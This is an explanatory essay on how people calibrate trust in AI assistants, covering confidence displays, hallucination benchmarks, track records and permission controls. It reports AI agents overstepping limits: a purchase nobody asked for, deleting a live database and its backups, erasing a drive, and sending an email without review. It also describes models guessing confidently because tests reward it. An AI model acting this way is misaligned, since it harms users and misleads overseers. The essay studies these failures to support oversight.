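| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Random guessing would give 0.5. The models' internal figures therefore held a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but the text conveyed little of it to people. People also overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

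In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment.

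However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could now recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Showing uncertainty helps people decide when to check an answer, so it is of little use to those who have no way to check.

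The models in these experiments are old, and the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People who use a more accurate assistant would overestimate it less, even if they were no better at spotting its mistakes.

### Hedges and percentages

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. For two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of uncertainty.

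| What participants saw | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but..." or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but..." or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without the AI did best, which is unsurprising given how often the AI was wrong.

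The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges still prompted some checking. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

Random hedges could do harm with a more accurate AI. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right (from 92.2% to 89.2%) and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong (from 43.6% to 52.0%). These rough estimates imply that hedging improves overall accuracy only if at least 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is 43%. Random hedging meets both thresholds when the AI is wrong half the time, but an AI that is wrong 5% of the time would have to be much better at hedging the answers that are wrong.

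Small changes in wording can also affect how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% on "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". A developer who replaced "pretty sure" with "fairly sure" might noticeably increase reliance without making the system more accurate. Developers need human judgements to learn how phrases sound to people. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), researchers had a model write 50 versions of the same answer at five levels of confidence, and people then annotated the wording.

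People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though the numbers look exact. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

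The team then showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Many of the screenshots indicated high or low confidence through a label, a speech bubble, a percentage or the wording. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so showing high rather than low confidence raised an answer's rating about as much as being correct did.

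Both effects are small. In the percentage version, low confidence was shown as 30%, yet the average rating for low-confidence answers was well above the middle of the scale. Participants also reported slightly less trust with percentages than with plain labels. They only rated an answer, so the experiment can't show which display would lead to better decisions.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

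A single confidence score for a long answer doesn't show which sentences are doubtful. *U-Lens* (2026) describes the user's job as locating, evaluating and responding to uncertainty. Highlighting doubtful sentences might help users locate it.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. One group saw a bar with a single number for the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the AI's argument with a number for each step. A third saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities, with darker red for less likely words. Everyone could open links or search the web.

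| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One figure for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A figure for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. The shading made them agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (88.6%, up from 82.7%) and when it was wrong (57.3%, up from 51.7%). Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words were reliable. Li and Aral's coloured highlighting had lowered trust, but it marked claims that a web search had failed to support, while the shading marked words the model was unlikely to choose.

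The diagram had a different drawback, because people seem to have used it as a substitute for checking. Those who saw it clicked on links for 31.8% of questions and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% in the group that saw no uncertainty. Relying on the diagram would be sensible if its figures were accurate, but models' confidence figures are often too high, even for wrong answers. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with accurate figures, so their results show the effect of current methods, not what better ones could achieve.

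Highlighting may be more useful when it shows people where they will need to act. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which programmers finished their tasks faster when software highlighted the parts of a program they were likely to edit.

### Why models guess

Users would need fewer warnings if models declined to answer when they were likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models guess because of how developers train and test them.

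In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has learned a million of them still can't work out the next one. The researchers show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has been through only this stage should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

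Their proof connects writing statements with sorting them into true and false. A model that gives higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones can also do this sorting. If the facts follow no pattern, the model will make errors in sorting and therefore in writing. Under the conditions of the proof, the share of errors in what the model writes is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

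A model can still avoid errors by saying "I don't know", and developers could teach it to do so in later training. Most tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. If a guess has a probability p of being right, it earns p points on average, which is always better than nothing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. A guess then earns p − k(1 − p), so it pays only if

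p > k / (1 + k).

If a test deducts one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A nine-point deduction raises that threshold to 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the most influential tests to stop penalising "I don't know". They think adding a few tests for hallucination (confident false statements) would achieve little while the main tests reward guessing.

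The argument shows that developers have a reason to let models guess, but not how much of the guessing comes from test scores. People's preferences may contribute too. Steyvers and colleagues point out that the people whose ratings shape a model's training tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, which can make a doubtful answer sound convincing.

### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. Models have no search or other tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. A separate model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

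The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct:

incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. These are the rates that Artificial Analysis reported in October and November 2026:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
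|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The wide range suggests that a capable model need not guess often. The rate can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

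The rate covers only the questions whose answers a model doesn't know, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much either, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 questions. The guesser knows 700 of the answers and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. The cautious model knows only 500 and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. When a model declines, the user does the task alone.

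| Result | Guesser | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 177 | 55 |
| Declined | 123 | 445 |
| Share of its answers that are right | 80% | 90% |
| Average payoff if the user checks every answer | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Average payoff if the user checks nothing | 0.4 | 4.6 |

Users who check answers do slightly better with the guesser, because it can answer more questions correctly and checking catches its mistakes. The cautious model is far better for users who don't check, who would do better working alone, for a payoff of 4, than using the guesser. Declining to answer therefore matters most for people who over-rely on AI.

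The benchmark's rates may differ from those in everyday use. Many assistants can search the web, which should leave fewer questions they can't answer. But few users tell a chatbot that they prefer no answer to a wrong one.

### Does hedging drive users away?

If people prefer confident systems, a company whose chatbot admits doubt may lose users to a more confident rival. The best evidence for this objection comes from the hedging experiment, after which Kim and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to use the AI system. Willingness averaged 3.25 on a five-point scale without hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal in its answers".

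But some reluctance to use the system was justified, because it was wrong half the time. It also hedged its right answers as often as its wrong ones. People would have less reason to complain about an assistant that was usually right and hedged only when it was likely to be wrong. The impersonal hedge did not put people off, with an average of 3.36, but it also improved their answers less.

Warren and colleagues' experiment suggests that a confident manner raises trust mainly until people find out whether the answer was right. At first, people trusted answers with some confidence displays slightly more than answers with others. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of display no longer made a significant difference to trust. Among people who had seen a sign of high or low confidence, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell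 by an average of 1.42 if it was wrong.

Users lose the most trust after confident mistakes, though this may be partly because their trust was higher to begin with. In the interviews, one teenager said that if the AI was highly confident and wrong, he would "probably not use AI again". Another participant was more forgiving of a mistake that came with a low-confidence warning. These reactions give companies a reason to admit doubt, but only if users discover the mistakes. A company whose users rarely check answers may gain more by sounding sure.

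People say they want to know when a chatbot is unsure, at least on serious subjects. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% considered this important for health advice, 59% for everyday questions such as recipes, and 42% for role-play and games. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer. An assistant that volunteered its doubts about a drug dose but not about a bedtime story would come closer to what these users say they want than one that hedged everything.

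## Can a track record tell users what to trust next?

An assistant's warnings help only if it can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Users can also judge it by how its past answers turned out, as they would a plumber or a weather forecast. A long enough record of checked answers can justify relying on its new answers without checking them, whatever confidence it reports. But the record has to be surprisingly long and come from similar tasks.

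### How many successes are enough?

Suppose a user checks n answers and finds no errors. If the system's true error rate is e and its errors are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for e gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* for side effects in small medical trials. With 30 or more checks, this is close to 3/n. After 30 clean checks, the error rate could still be about 10%.

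In the delegation model, users do better not checking the AI's work if it is right more than 95.5% of the time. To be 95% confident that it is, a user needs to make about 65 checks in a row without finding an error. The number of checks needed rises almost in proportion to the harm an unnoticed error would do.

| Cost of an unnoticed error | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean checks needed | Time needed at one check per working day |
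|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.5% | About 65 | 3 months |
| 400 | 0.5% | About 600 | 2.4 years |
| 4,000 | 0.05% | About 6,000 | 24 years |

Even a system accurate enough to use unchecked may make errors while users are still checking it. A system that is right 97% of the time has only a 14% chance of getting through 65 checks without an error. If the user finds one error, the number of checks needed rises from 65 to 103. Many users will therefore check for longer than they need to, but at 97% accuracy this costs them only 0.68 per task.

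The 95% standard is stricter than the delegation model requires. A user who cares only about the average payoff needs their best estimate of the error rate to be below 4.5%, even if its upper bound is higher. If they start out treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, their best estimate after n checks without an error is 1/(n + 2). That estimate falls below 4.5% after 21 checks. If an error loses the user 4,000, the threshold is lower and reaching it takes about 2,000 checks. People who fear a large loss have reason to wait for the longer record that the 95% standard requires.

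These figures also assume that the checks catch every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical researchers that finding no side effects doesn't prove a treatment has none, and advises them to ask how thorough the search was. If a user's checks catch only four errors in five, the user needs 81 clean checks instead of 65.

### Does success on one task predict success on another?

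A track record supports trusting an assistant's unchecked answers only on tasks like those in the record. Suppose a user has checked 65 answers and found no errors, but 50 were grammar corrections and only 15 were answers to tax questions. Those 15 answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 18% on tax questions. Someone who used an assistant for 20 unrelated kinds of task would need 1,300 error-free checks, 65 for each kind.

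A shorter track record would be enough if success on one kind of task were good evidence of success on another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied when people make this inference. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The questions covered 79 tasks from two standard benchmarks.

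For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses in total. The trained model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

So people don't assume a model can do arithmetic because it knows about sitcoms. But some of the inferences they do make are wrong. People who saw a model solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, got the economics problem right and the arithmetic wrong.

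Mistakes like this can make a more capable model worse for its users. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a stronger one that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user might correctly use the weaker model only for arithmetic, but conclude that the stronger one can do all of mathematics.

Suppose the three kinds of problem are equally common and the user checks nothing. With the delegation model's usual values, the user averages 6 with the weaker model, getting 10 for arithmetic and 4 for doing each kind of calculus alone. The average with the stronger model is −6.7, because the user loses 40 on every single-variable problem. If an unnoticed error lost the user only 1, the stronger model would be slightly better, at 6.3. A user who knew about the stronger model's weakness would average 8.

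The evidence that this happens with real models is less convincing. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their successes and failures matched people's expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1. When they weighted wrong answers heavily, to represent a user who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored best, at 0.392.

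These last two scores are very close, and the expectations came from the trained language model, not directly from people. The scoring also did not reward a model for making fewer mistakes overall. GPT-4's low score therefore suggests that people would be slightly worse at anticipating its mistakes, but not that those mistakes would do more harm in total.

### Mistakes that seem unreasonable

People may also judge an AI as they would judge a person. A person who fails an easy exam question will probably fail the hard ones, but a language model may not. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school maths problems to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard.

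Participants expected problems that are hard for people to be hard for ChatGPT too. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' estimate of ChatGPT's chances of solving it was 3.2 points lower. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

In another experiment, 117 participants could learn from a track record. They assigned 60 maths problems to either an AI or a person and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on the easy ones and 23% on the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

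When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, only 55% of participants chose this policy, and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% used the AI for everything. The humanlike design seems to have encouraged people to assume that an AI good at hard problems must also be good at easy ones.

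But 60 results are also a short record. If someone split the 30 easy problems evenly between the AI and people, the AI would, by luck, look at least as good as people about 30% of the time. Some participants may therefore have drawn a sensible conclusion from misleading results. However, luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the two groups, because both saw the same kind of evidence.

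Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether unreasonable mistakes put people off using a real product. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData, matches each question to a stock of answers people have already vetted, so when it makes a mistake, it gives a good answer to a different question. For example, two parents asked which car seat to buy. One got advice on where to install a car seat, and the other got advice on brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

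The researchers collected pairs of mistakes like these. Other parents had rated the two mistakes in each pair equally useless but thought a reasonable person much more likely to make one than the other. In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read three useful answers from Dewey and then two mistakes. About half saw the more reasonable mistakes, and the rest saw the less reasonable ones.

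| Outcome | More reasonable mistakes | Less reasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Asked the chatbot a question within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust fell in both groups after the mistakes, but it fell 75% more among parents who saw the less reasonable ones. The second row of the table is valuable because few studies follow people from an AI's mistakes to their later use of it. But the row represents only about 15 people in one group and six in the other, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The choice of link is stronger evidence, though it measures interest in the chatbot at the end of a survey.

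A more recent experiment did not find that mistakes on easy tasks reduced reliance more than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

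Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that what matters is whether people can see a pattern in the failures. Their participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to notice. Users can't learn a pattern from an error such as answering a question about car seats with information about baby food.

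The bids also changed less than the record justified. If the tool kept succeeding at the rates people had seen, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a fall of 20 cents. The bids fell by only 6 cents. Some people may have doubted that they could write a good enough prompt, which would explain low bids after a nearly perfect record.

### Slow learning and confident errors

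*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how fast people learn from an AI's record. The 240 participants worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks, with ten questions in each. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. After every question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right on the next one.

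They changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under probability theory, given their starting beliefs. They also carried impressions from one task to the next. When someone's estimate at the end of a task was 10 points higher, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. On that basis, someone who had correctly learned that the assistant got 90% of the pictures right would start the next task 18 to 24 points more optimistic than someone who had learned that it got 30% of the grammar right.

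Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between tasks as a mistake, because the tasks in their simulation were unrelated. But a model that does well on one real task may well be better than average at others, and users don't know how much trust to carry over.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game and found that confident errors can do lasting damage to trust. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned whether it was. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

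The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was right. One group saw ten normal rounds, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal rounds. Their average bet after the errors was 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal rounds. They judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89% in the other group.

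Correct answers given with low confidence damaged trust less than confident errors did, but they reduced participants' winnings almost as much. Participants won an average of 4.2 cents a round after these underconfident answers, 4.0 after confident errors, and 5.2 when the AI behaved normally throughout.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to round 40 | Average bet, after round 40 | Judged correctly, up to round 40 | Judged correctly, after round 40 |
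|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| One | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| Five | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| Nine | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

After seeing five errors, people eventually became almost as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as those who had seen none. But they kept making smaller bets, which suggests they were still less willing to act on their judgment.

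Some caution was reasonable. In normal rounds, an answer with more than 55% confidence was always right, so the errors broke a rule people had been relying on. But 45 normal rounds should have restored more of their trust than they did. Slow learning of the kind Biswas and colleagues measured could explain this, because someone who gives each new success too little weight will take a long time to regain trust after a run of errors.

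The distrust also spread from one subject to another. In a version with both maths and trivia questions, Dhuliawala and colleagues put the confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a court case may therefore become warier of its cooking advice, even if that advice is no worse.

### When an update changes the system

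A track record describes the version of the system that produced it. If a developer replaces a model every two months, someone who checks one tax answer per working day will make about 40 checks on each version and never reach 65. New versions can behave very differently. For example, guessing fell sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

The old record still has some value if the new model resembles its predecessor. If a user counted each old check as half a new one, 65 clean checks on the old model would count as about 33, and the user would need 32 more to get back to 65. But users rarely know enough about an update to judge how much the old checks should count, and a developer can change a system without changing its name.

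People often don't discount a system's track record after an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) suggests that users may assume the latest version is the best. It also describes how an update can substantially reduce the joint performance of a person and an AI, because the person has learned when to trust the old version. Performance recovers only as they learn the new version's mistakes.

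An update can therefore do harm even if it makes the system more accurate on average. Suppose a new version fixes the errors in tax answers that an accountant has learned to look for, but introduces fewer new ones in a place she has stopped checking. More mistakes may now reach her clients.

### Published accuracy and personal experience

A published track record could spare users the work of building their own. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how people combine a published accuracy figure with what they see for themselves. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

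Some participants read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions. Those who read 90% or 95% switched to the model's prediction more often. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 cases. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched before this feedback, but only 1.4% afterwards.

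In another experiment with 1,042 people, the model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time in the first half, depending on the participant, then made the same predictions for everyone in the second. People followed it more in the second half if it had been more accurate in the first.

Users can be wrong to give direct experience so much weight. A model that is right on 16 of 20 cases could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%. With 500 cases, the number Yin and colleagues used, a result of 90% would have a margin of error of about three points. The larger test deserves more weight if its cases resemble the user's own, but personal experience may be the better guide if they don't.

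People may understand a published accuracy figure and still not use it well. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make an accuracy figure easier to understand without necessarily improving how people relied on the system.

Telling users where a system fails is more promising. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people labelled 30 items with an AI's help, and some also read descriptions of cases it tended to get wrong. The descriptions improved performance on reviews and pictures of birds. On satellite images, they helped at first, but the advantage faded as people gained experience.

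### Benchmarks as public records

The main published records for general-purpose AI are benchmark scores. Developers announce them with new models, and independent testers such as Artificial Analysis compile their own. Benchmarks have the advantage of size, since they can contain thousands of questions, while a user may check only a few dozen answers.

They can also affect people's opinions of a model even after people have used it. In an experiment reported in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models. Beforehand, they read a page with reasoning and creativity scores from LMArena, a public ranking. A third saw the page for the model they would use, a third for a better model, and a third for a worse one.

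After three tasks, people who had seen the page for a better model still rated their model more highly than people who had seen the page for a worse one, although the gap had narrowed. When inventing funny acronyms, the first group also stayed about twice as close to the model's wording. But the quality of people's work depended on the model they actually used, not the page they had seen.

The experiment required participants to read the page and pass a test on it, so it doesn't show how many people would look up a benchmark on their own. Chatbots don't usually display their benchmark scores beside their answers, and many users may know only that a model is new or that a colleague recommended it.

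People who look up a model's track record may find nothing about their own work. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants a model to answer clients' emails and has no benchmark to consult. The Remote Labor Index uses real paid projects, but few office workers would find their own tasks in it. Even when a benchmark closely matches the work, a good average score can hide poor results on unusual cases.

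The test of chatbots before the US midterm elections came closer to what a user needs because it gave each service's error rate on a single subject. That is more useful to a voter than a high score on a general test.

Developers can also tune models to a benchmark, deliberately or not. If the questions are public, they may end up in a model's training data, so the model can repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Most tests also reward guessing, so training models to guess raises their scores while making their answers less trustworthy.

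Choosing the best result can inflate a score. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 200 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. By luck, the best one will score about 85%. If the developer publishes that score, users will expect a quarter fewer errors than they will get.

Independent testers can reduce these problems by keeping questions secret, replacing them regularly and testing every model the same way. But independent tests can still contain mistakes, as τ-bench's airline tasks did.

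Rankings based on users' opinions have another weakness. Morabito and colleagues found that changes in people's opinion of a model depended on whether it had met their expectations, not on how good their work was, and concluded that public rankings partly measure expectations. This matters less when a site hides the models' names until people have voted, as Search Arena does, unless users recognise a model by its style. The study may also have missed a link with quality, because another AI graded the work and agreed only modestly with human graders.

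### A record from the user's own organisation

A user's own record is relevant to their work, which a benchmark may not be, but it is much smaller. An organisation can build a record that is both relevant and large by pooling its employees' checks. If 50 employees each check two AI-processed expense reports a week, they will have 100 results after a week, enough to meet the 65-check standard if all are correct.

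Each kind of task should have its own record, showing the number of checks, the seriousness of the errors and the version of the system. An employee about to give the AI an expense report might see that 412 of the last 420 checked reports were right. The 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 3.4%, low enough to rely on the AI unchecked if an error costs 40. A long enough record can therefore justify unchecked reliance even if it contains some errors.

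If the system had just changed, the employee might also see that all 38 reports checked since the update were right. Taken alone, those 38 results are compatible with an error rate of up to 7.6%, so the organisation should go back to checking every report for a while unless it has good reason to think the old results still apply.

A success rate can mislead users when it is based on only a few checks. Biswas and colleagues suggest that an assistant could display a message such as "8/10 factual responses verified this session". But eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%, and users may take the 80% too literally.

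The organisation also has to choose at random which outputs to check. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reports look fine and 2% of them contain errors, while the other 100 look doubtful and 30% contain errors. The true success rate is 95.2%, just below the threshold for unchecked reliance. If employees check only the doubtful reports, the recorded success rate will be 70%. If they send the doubtful reports to a specialist and record only the rest, it will be 98%.

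Random checks have to continue after people start relying on the system, because otherwise nobody will notice if it gets worse. In the delegation model, checking one report in 20 would cost an average of only 0.1 per report, compared with 2 per report for checking them all.

Deciding how narrowly to define a task is harder. "Finance" is too broad to be much use to someone with an unusual tax question, but a category for each type of tax question might collect only a few results a year. The organisation could start with broad categories and split one when its errors are concentrated in a particular kind of case. Small firms could pool results with similar firms, though differences in their work would make the record less relevant.

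Even a large organisation will struggle to build a long enough record for the most serious errors. When an error costs 4,000, the organisation needs 6,000 clean results, which would take 60 weeks to collect at 100 checks a week. The developer may well have replaced the model by then. For tasks like these, people will usually have to keep checking the AI's work, however good its record looks.

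## Permissions, audits and liability as substitutes for trust

When an error could do serious harm, a long record of checked outputs is one way to find out whether an AI deserves trust. Another approach is to reduce that harm, or to have someone else pay for the damage. People often depend on things they can't judge. Few bank customers could make sense of their bank's accounts, but they deposit their wages anyway, partly because deposit insurance would repay them if the bank failed.

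In the delegation model, protection of this kind lowers L, the loss from an unnoticed error. If L falls from 40 to 4, the accuracy above which relying on the AI unchecked beats checking falls from 95.5% to 75%. Someone who correctly believes that the AI is right 80% of the time would then stop checking and get 7.2 per task, up from 6.8. Their opinion of the AI would not have changed, so limiting the damage can increase worthwhile use without increasing trust.

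Permissions work better for an agent's actions than for a chatbot's answers. Software can stop an agent from spending more than $50, but it can't limit what someone does after reading bad medical advice.

### Spending limits, undo and asking first

A spending limit directly caps one kind of loss. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and the agent bought him a dozen for about $31. A $20 limit on each purchase would have prevented this, but an agent could still make fifty purchases of $19, so total spending needs a limit too.

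An undo feature protects users only if a copy of their data survives. In one of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Another agent erased a drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Backups therefore need to be stored where the agent can't access them.

Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so the agent can ask the user first. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied when people want an agent to ask. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, for five everyday tasks and rate each task from 1 to 5.

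| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 objected. They were much less concerned about the assignment, although submitting the wrong version could have hurt their grades. The agent only identified the file, so they could check it before submitting it. These ratings suggest that people want to set an agent's autonomy separately for each kind of task.

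Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students' dissatisfaction came from unauthorised actions, not errors. The study is weak evidence for that comparison, because most of the outputs were good and the students had few serious errors to object to. The email also got the lowest rating for success, which may explain some of the lower trust. The task was to have the agent write and send the email, but the students seem to have wanted to review it before it was sent. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a review.

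### Asking every time or only when it matters

If people want to check important actions before they happen, an agent could ask them to approve everything it does. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with two others in a study of 450 people. Participants provided personal information, including things they didn't want others in the conversation to know. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Some participants had to approve every message, some approved only messages that a second model had flagged as sensitive, and some could only watch.

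People who approved only the flagged messages felt more in control, trusted the agent more and worried less about privacy than those who approved every message. They may also have been slightly better at noticing when the agent revealed something private. In that group 68% noticed, compared with 62% of those who approved everything and 58% of those who could only watch. The second model missed about one disclosure in six.

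The extra trust did not make people significantly more willing to use the agent. They were more willing when the agent couldn't see the information they had marked as private, or had none of their information, than when it could see everything. Restricting access can therefore remove an obstacle that better answers would not. However, the researchers measured willingness after a short simulation, not later use.

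### Approval fatigue

Approval requests protect people only if they read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

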